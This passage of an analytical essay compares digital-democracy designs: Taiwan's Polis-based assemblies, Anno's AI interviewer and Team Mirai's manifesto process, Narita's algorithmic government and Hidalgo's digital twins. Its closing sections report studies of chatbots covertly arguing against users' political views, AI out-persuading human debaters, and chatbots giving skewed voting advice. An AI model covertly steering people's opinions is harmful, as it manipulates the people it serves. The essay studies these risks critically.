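The sample was less representative than the recruitment method suggests. About 88% of participants had a college degree or higher, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. When the interviewer asked whether any groups had been hard to bring in, Tang replied "Not at all", which doesn't fit the ministry's own figures.

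Tang also gives the assembly much of the credit for two laws that parliament passed that year, the Digital Signature Act in May and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. Tang says participants wanted advertisers to prove their identity, platforms to pay for losses from unsigned scam advertisements, and the government to slow connections to foreign platforms that refused to accept liability.

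The fraud act contains versions of all three. It requires platforms to verify advertisers, label AI-generated likenesses of people in advertisements, suspend suspicious advertisers and remove reported scams within 24 hours, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Platforms that fail to act on reported scams may have to compensate victims, and serious offenders face restrictions on their traffic.

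The 2024 records support a more modest claim. The assembly's published survey results cover labels, suspensions and fines, but not compensation for scam victims or slower connections. In April, Tang presented three points of consensus at the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*: labels and sources for AI output, suspension of accounts that persistently deceive, and watermarks on AI-generated content. The first two have counterparts in the fraud act, and the third is close to the act's labelling rule.

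Other provisions probably originated before the assembly. The Taipei Times (2023) had already reported a 24-hour removal rule for fake investment advertisements. Only four days after the assembly, Tang said in a conversation published by SayIt (2024) that the ministry was going to require digital signatures from all advertisers. Officials were probably already preparing this measure and learned from the assembly that the public supported it, though they may simply have moved quickly.

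The assembly had no binding power. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* calls the participants' views "important references" for policy. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that parliament passed the fraud laws in two months without much debate. Tang later said, citing official sources, that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. Even if that figure is right, it measures the effect of the law and its enforcement, and can't show how much the assembly contributed.

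### vTaiwan today

vTaiwan itself had doubts about the fraud act. In December 2024 it held a discussion about whether the law gave the government too much power at the expense of human rights, a question its organisers thought parliament had neglected. By then vTaiwan had lost its direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a group of five to seven active volunteers whose events attract about 50 people, typically aged 20 to 40 and well educated. A consultation on AI regulation that month drew 104 online voters and 44 people in person, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

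The volunteers now use language models to summarise what each Polis group believes, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. This check is useful because AI can misrepresent what people said. When the volunteers tried using it to remove offensive wording from comments, it replaced a Chinese word that can mean either a driver or someone who collects cash for fraudsters with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused participants. vTaiwan's organisers say they have no firm figures on how many policies their work has directly shaped.

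### Anno's campaign

Anno used several of these ideas in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. One influence was *Plurality*, a book by Tang and the economist Glen Weyl about using technology to help people cooperate across their differences. Nishio's *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* lists the campaign's articles on its methods. One article presents broad listening as a way for everyone to become Prince Shotoku, a statesman who, according to legend, could listen to ten people at once.

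The campaign's main tool for this was Talk to the City, an open-source program that processes the text of comments, unlike Polis. A language model first breaks each comment into separate points. "The buses are late and the nursery closes too early" would become one point about buses and one about childcare. The program converts each point into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups points with similar numbers, and has the model write a title and summary for each group. A campaign worker can then read a few pages of summaries instead of thousands of comments.

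This saves participants from having to vote on statements, but it means the campaign can't measure support. Three hundred comments about nurseries might come from 300 people or from 30 who commented repeatedly, and they don't show what everyone else thinks. A model can also misread a comment, as vTaiwan's volunteers discovered, and few people will check the original.

Anno also put his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and suggest changes to it. Anyone could propose an edit, and the campaign decided whether to accept it. The best available count comes from *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025), notes on a campaign member's site, which list 104 proposals, 85 of them adopted. That is a high rate, but it doesn't show how important the changes were. Few people took part. Even if every proposal had come from a different Tokyo voter, there would have been fewer than one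 for every thousand votes Anno received.

The AI avatar, by contrast, mostly explained Anno's policies to voters. Schneier and Sanders report that it answered 8,600 questions about the manifesto during a continuous 17-day livestream, or about 500 a day. The campaign also learned from the questions what people wanted to know.

Anno received 154,638 votes, or 2.3%, and came fifth of 56 candidates, according to Nishio and Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*. This was a strong result for a 33-year-old with no party behind him, and it shows that a small team could run such a campaign and attract attention with it. But we can't conclude from the result that listening to voters won him the votes. Some people may have liked the avatar's novelty or Anno's background as an engineer. Hasegawa, in *2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, finds that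 independent candidates also benefited from public scepticism about political parties.

### Team Mirai

Anno founded a party, Team Mirai ("team future"), in May 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported. For that summer's upper house election, the party replaced the GitHub process with a "talking manifesto", in which people discussed policy with an AI interviewer that turned their suggestions into proposed edits. AI made proposals much easier to submit, and the number rose from 104 the year before to 8,559. The party adopted 159 of them directly and drew on another 95, about three times as many as Anno's campaign had used the year before. The share of proposals that had some effect on the manifesto fell from 82% to about 3%.

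Team Mirai won 2.56% of the proportional vote in that election and one seat, which went to Anno. In the lower house election of February 2026 it won 11 seats with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9%, according to Asia Times. Its methods were only part of its appeal. In Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026), Anno said the party's priority was lower social security premiums, and The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) also mentions government chatbots and self-driving buses. The party's volunteers publish their software on GitHub, where rival parties can access it. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the party plans to limit its candidates in the local elections of spring 2027 and build a record in parliament, partly by submitting bills jointly with other parties.

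## Who sets the goals and who decides in each design?

All four proposals start from the complaint that a government learns too little from a vote every few years. Narita would make elections one of several channels for public opinion instead of the only one, as Nishio observes in notes on the book. Tang counts how many bits of information a ballot carries. Hidalgo opens his talk with turnout figures. Over thirty years, median turnout was 67% in presidential elections around the world and 42% in elections to the European Parliament. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that he wants to involve many people in policymaking, get a detailed answer from each, and extract something usable from the answers.

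They disagree about almost everything that follows from this.

| | Narita | Hidalgo | Tang | Anno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in? | Internet activity, camera footage, election results and other records | Questionnaire answers, plus what the owner reads, buys and posts | Statements and votes on them, or group discussions | Comments, suggested edits and interviews with an AI |
| Do people give it knowingly? | Mostly not | Yes, though they produced much of it for other purposes | Yes | Yes |
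| Who sets the goals? | An algorithm infers them | Whoever drafts the bill | Officials choose the issue and participants suggest aims | The party, after hearing from voters |
| What does the software compute? | The weight of each goal and the effects of each policy | Each owner's likely vote, and the total | Groups of opinion and the points they share | Topics, summaries and draft edits |
| Who makes the final decision? | The algorithm | The twins in the distant vision, existing institutions in the trials he wants now | Ministers and parliament | The party for its manifesto, parliament for laws |
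| How can a citizen correct an error? | No clear route | Override the twin, retrain it or switch algorithms | Add a statement, vote on others, or press officials | Propose an edit, or vote for another party |

Tang's and Anno's columns describe working methods. Hidalgo's describes a proposal that researchers have only partly tested, and Narita's describes a proposal from a book, so much of that column would depend on who built the system. The table also doesn't show that citizens talk to each other in Taiwan's assembly and vTaiwan's meetings, while Anno's interviewer talks to each voter separately.

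The biggest disagreement is over who sets the goals. In Narita's design, as Sugitani explains it, data lead to decisions without politicians in between, which should remove bias. But someone still has to choose the data and write the algorithm. Nishio's *On Democracy in the 21.5th Century*, a set of notes on another writer's essay, lists rule by technocrats among the problems of unconscious data democracy.

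It is also hard to tell whether the algorithm has found the right goals. In *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, König and Wenzelburger (2026) compare political decisions with credit scoring. A bank can train a model to predict defaults because it knows which past borrowers repaid, but there is no such record of correct answers on abortion or same-sex marriage. König and Wenzelburger accept algorithms that choose the means to a goal politicians have already set, but argue that finding the goals should be left to democratic politics. This objection is weaker against Hidalgo's proposal, because the owner of a digital twin can check its predictions.

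Anno's party, Team Mirai, sets its own goals but doesn't fully control the conversations that inform them. Noema reports that the published code of the party's chatbot included a list of blocked terms, and that the chatbot ran on Claude, on which Anthropic had set its own limits. It is unclear whether the party knew about the specific restrictions.

### Closing a bus route

Suppose a city of 100,000 people is considering closing a bus route that 2,000 of them use. Closing it would save €600,000 a year, or €6 per resident. The riders would lose an average of €500 each in time and extra fares, or €1 million in total. On these figures the city should keep the route, but the other 98% of residents have little reason to care.

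Narita's system could learn from tickets and phone locations who rides the bus, when, and whether they are going to work or to a hospital. It could also estimate how much the route matters to them from what they do when the bus doesn't come. Suppose that during a strike one rider pays €15 for a taxi, and another, who can't afford one, stays at home and misses an appointment. The data would make the bus seem more important to the first rider, when the real difference is what they can afford. If errors like this pushed the estimated loss below €300 per rider, the algorithm would close the route. The data would also leave out people who would take the bus if it came more often.

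Taiwan made a similar mistake with face masks in 2020. Tang recalled in a public dialogue with Azuma in March 2026 that the government had tried to distribute masks so that everyone was equally far from a supply. The opposition found from the open data that ten kilometres was a ten-minute metro ride in the city but could mean a three-hour wait for a bus in the countryside. It designed another method and raised it in parliament, and the government adopted it within three days, according to the dialogue. A system that measured only the distance to the next bus stop could make the same error. Politicians would be mascots under Narita's design, so it is hard to say who would challenge the error as the opposition did, or who would answer for the closure. Riders would have to complain to whoever maintained the algorithm.

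Each of Hidalgo's twins has one vote, so the count ignores how much its owner depends on the bus, even if the twin has plenty of data on this. An ordinary referendum has the same flaw. Assume for simplicity that all 100,000 residents have a twin, that all 2,000 riders oppose closure, and that 60% of the other residents support it to save money. Closure wins by 58,800 votes to 41,200, even if every twin votes as its owner would.

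Quadratic voting is one possible remedy. As Noema describes it, each voter gets a budget of credits, and the credits required rise with the square of the number of votes, so ten votes take 100 credits. If each rider spends 100 credits and everyone else spends one, the riders cast 20,000 votes and closure loses by 59,200 to 58,800. Noema's objection is that people may not know how much they care or have time to work it out. Twins could help, though they would then have to predict how much people care as well. If the twins' vote were binding, thousands of citizens would be responsible for the result, many of whom had let their twins vote automatically and had never heard of the route. In an unofficial trial, the council would still be responsible for the decision.

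In a Polis consultation, the result would depend on who took part. If 1% of residents joined, including 1% of riders, only 20 of the 1,000 participants would be riders, and the software would probably place them in a larger group. But riders have more reason to join. If a tenth of them did, along with 1% of everyone else, they would be 200 of 1,180 participants, perhaps enough to form their own group. A statement in favour of closure would then score badly, because Polis multiplies the groups' levels of support together. Somebody might also suggest a smaller bus that runs on request, an option that neither ticket data nor a yes-or-no vote would produce. Polis would still miss riders who don't go online, and it would count a mild preference the same as a strong one. The council would receive the results, make the decision and answer for it.

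Anno's interviewer could ask residents why the route matters. One might explain that she takes it to dialysis three times a week and has no other way to get there. Schneier and Sanders describe a 40-minute interview about shrinking Japan's parliament in which the software kept asking the respondent for reasons and testing them on specific cases. The risk comes when software summarises the answers. In that consultation, it reduced more than 36,000 messages to thirteen findings, and a summary that short could easily leave out a few dialysis patients. Anno says he uses these tools to learn about views he would otherwise miss, not to count votes, because the people who use them are not a representative sample. A council that did the same would have to make its own judgement about the riders' needs and defend it at the next election.

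### Should politics follow existing preferences?

Takehiro Ohya, a philosopher of law at Keio University, uses the term "Database Politics" for systems that predict what people will want from records of what they do. His main example is Azuma's book, but the description also fits Narita's design. Ohya accepts part of the case for such systems. When fast-food restaurants ask customers which new products they want, healthy food always ranks high, but then nobody buys it. Data on how cars move could also help a city choose a better site for a bridge than its politicians could.

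However, people can only choose among things that already exist. Entrepreneurs offer them something new and sometimes change what they want. Ohya thinks politicians have to do this as well. When European countries abolished the death penalty, many of their citizens opposed the change, but now they regard not having the death penalty as natural. On this view, politicians are fairly free to act between elections so that they can be "normative entrepreneurs" and anticipate opinions that nobody holds yet. To do so, they may even have to avoid listening to citizens as they are now.

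The example shows that opinion can follow the law, but not that politicians usually choose well when they defy the public, because Ohya picked a case that most Europeans now consider a success. Ohya admits that many entrepreneurs fail, and a failed law harms more people than a failed product. The argument therefore works best for leaders whom voters can remove. It applies partly to Tang's consultations, which also record present opinion but leave a minister free to go against the result.

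Narita's best reply is that his algorithm would follow people's goals but could still override their opinions about policy. For example, most people might support the death penalty and also want to prevent murder and avoid executing the innocent. If the evidence showed that abolition served those goals better, the algorithm could abolish the death penalty against majority opinion, perhaps sooner than a politician worried about voters would.

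This is a good answer when people are mistaken about a policy's effects, but it is less convincing when their goals change. Suppose people give retribution a weight of 0.7 and avoiding wrongful executions a weight of 0.3, and after twenty years without the death penalty those weights have swapped. If keeping the death penalty serves only the first goal and abolishing it serves only the second, abolition scores lower under the earlier weights and higher under the later ones. The algorithm has only the earlier weights when it decides. Its designers could have it forecast future weights, but it might then choose whichever policy would give people the goals that are easiest to satisfy.

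Hidalgo can reply that twins don't write bills. Politicians and campaigners would still propose things that nobody had thought of, and they could use the twins' predicted votes to estimate how many people they still had to persuade. Owners who changed their minds during the debate could correct their twins. This reply works as long as the predictions are advisory. In Ohya's example, many people came to support the new law only after living under it, and a senate of twins trained on their earlier views might have rejected it if its votes were binding.

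In their dialogue, Tang and Azuma worried more about people who don't fit the system than about leadership. Tang argued that once a government tries to maximise any measure, it starts to treat people who can't raise the score as noise and eventually filters them out. In Tang's view, democracies should look for solutions that are "good enough" on matters people have to decide together, and leave room for disagreement elsewhere. This is a direct objection to choosing whichever policy has the highest score, although neither speaker mentioned Narita.

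Azuma said politics has to make room for people like the narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who insists that two plus two equals five because he finds a perfectly rational world suffocating. Azuma also said that technology for democracy mostly helps those already willing to believe in it. This is a problem for Tang as well, because Polis can preserve disagreement among its users but can't include the views of people who refuse to use it.

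Azuma also distinguished between using AI to extend one's own abilities and having it act in one's place. Tang compared the latter to sending a robot to the gym to lift weights, which might put you at the top of the leaderboard while your muscles waste away. The same criticism applies to a twin on autopilot. Hidalgo could answer that almost nobody reads thousands of bills now, so people would lose no skill by delegating most of them. But this defends the autopilot only for decisions that its owner would otherwise have ignored.

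Anno's position shows how hard it can be to listen and lead at once. When people asked about the American attack on Iran, he said there wasn't enough information yet and they should start thinking about it together, and critics attacked him for this. Azuma, who considers him a friend, found the answer honest but thought voters expect a politician to take a position before all the facts are known.

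According to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026), Team Mirai collected more than 6,000 suggestions before the February 2026 election and then declined to promise the sales tax cut that the major parties were offering. It proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead. Noema reports that a significant minority of voters already doubted the tax cut. The party was therefore representing an existing opinion that others had neglected, which is less than Ohya asks of politicians.

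### Nishio's two types

The most direct comparison of Narita with Tang comes from Hirokazu Nishio, who worked on Anno's campaign. Narita does not appear to have debated Tang or Anno in public. Tang and Anno are much closer. Tang says that Anno read *Plurality* a month before the vote and decided to base his campaign on it.

Nishio had earlier described Narita's idea as fully automated broad listening, and suggested that readers dismissed it as a fantasy partly because Narita's book came out before ChatGPT. *Narita-type digital democracy and Audrey-type digital democracy* (Nishio, 2025) places the two designs at opposite ends of a spectrum. Nishio argues that a system left alone "falls to N", Narita's type, and that people can postpone this by working towards Tang's type but can never fully reach it. Nishio is unsure whether this effort is right, or where on the spectrum to put market-based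 systems such as futarchy, in which a government chooses policies based on bets about their effects.

These brief notes don't explain why the drift should happen. One plausible reason is that discussion takes up people's time and needs organisers, while software that summarises what people have already said gets cheaper every year. Taiwan offers some evidence for this. After a visit there, Anno reported that use of the Join platform had shrunk and that it had lost its engineering support and, when Tang left government, its best-known advocate. According to Schneier and Sanders, he concluded that his own tools must be able to run fully automatically, without a charismatic leader. That is a sensible response to Join's decline, and also a step in the direction Nishio describes.

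*2024-06 Broad Listening* (2024), a collection of social media posts, includes one from a supporter of Anno who hoped that AI would identify what citizens really need and make politicians and elections unnecessary. Anno's current practice is different, because he and his party still choose which proposals to accept. It would move towards Narita's type if they made a habit of accepting every recommendation in the summary.

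### How each could be manipulated

Anyone who knows what a system measures can try to change the measurement. Under Narita's design, the bus riders could make extra trips before the decision. They would have to spend time and money on these trips, so faking behaviour is harder than clicking a button, but a company that wanted the route closed could afford to pay people to stay off the bus. If the algorithm were published, citizens could find its mistakes, but they could also learn which behaviour to fake. Azuma believes that people are already distorting how they express themselves to make it easier for AI to process what they say. People would have a much stronger reason to distort their behaviour if governments acted on the data.

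Digital twins could be biased without anyone intending it. In a working paper described by Noema, Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall asked five major chatbots for voting advice on behalf of simulated Japanese voters. For voters with left-leaning views, the chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. Most major news outlets had blocked AI systems, but the party's website and newspaper were open to them, and they sometimes mistook the newspaper for independent journalism. This weakens one of Hidalgo's safeguards, that users can choose among competing algorithms, because all five chatbots relied on the same sources and made the same mistake. A party could exploit this by publishing large amounts of text for twins to read.

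Polis is more exposed to organised voting. Suppose two groups each give 70% support to replacing the bus with a minibus, for a score of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). A taxi firm then recruits 150 people to vote alike on every statement. If the software treats them as a third group, and only 5% of them support the minibus, its score drops to about 0.025, and the proposal no longer looks like common ground even though it remains popular. Random selection, which Taiwan used for most of its 2024 assembly, makes this much harder because people can't join just by volunteering.

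Anno's method risks changing the opinions it collects, because Team Mirai's interviewer answers questions and sometimes challenges what voters think. By March 2026, people had spent about 8,000 hours with the interviewer, according to Schneier on Security. There is no evidence that the party uses it to persuade people covertly, but two studies from 2026 suggest how effective such persuasion could be.

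*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people could change others' minds on British political issues. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Most of its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

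In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific basic income proposal had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw basic income mentioned.

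That result is reassuring about everyday chatbots but much less so about political interviewers. Someone who opens Team Mirai's interviewer has already agreed to discuss policy, so the main obstacle in the experiment is gone. A neutral interviewer should still have an effect smaller than 21 points, because the researchers had told their chatbot to argue. A slanted interviewer is probably closer to a smaller test in the same study, in which participants discussed social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation, and some of the shift remained three weeks later.

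A slanted AI interviewer would change voters' opinions, and the party would then mistake the changed opinions for what voters had thought all along. Team Mirai partly guards against this by publishing the interviews anonymously, so outsiders can look for leading questions. It could also limit the length of the AI's replies, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found, and record each person's opinion before and after the interview.
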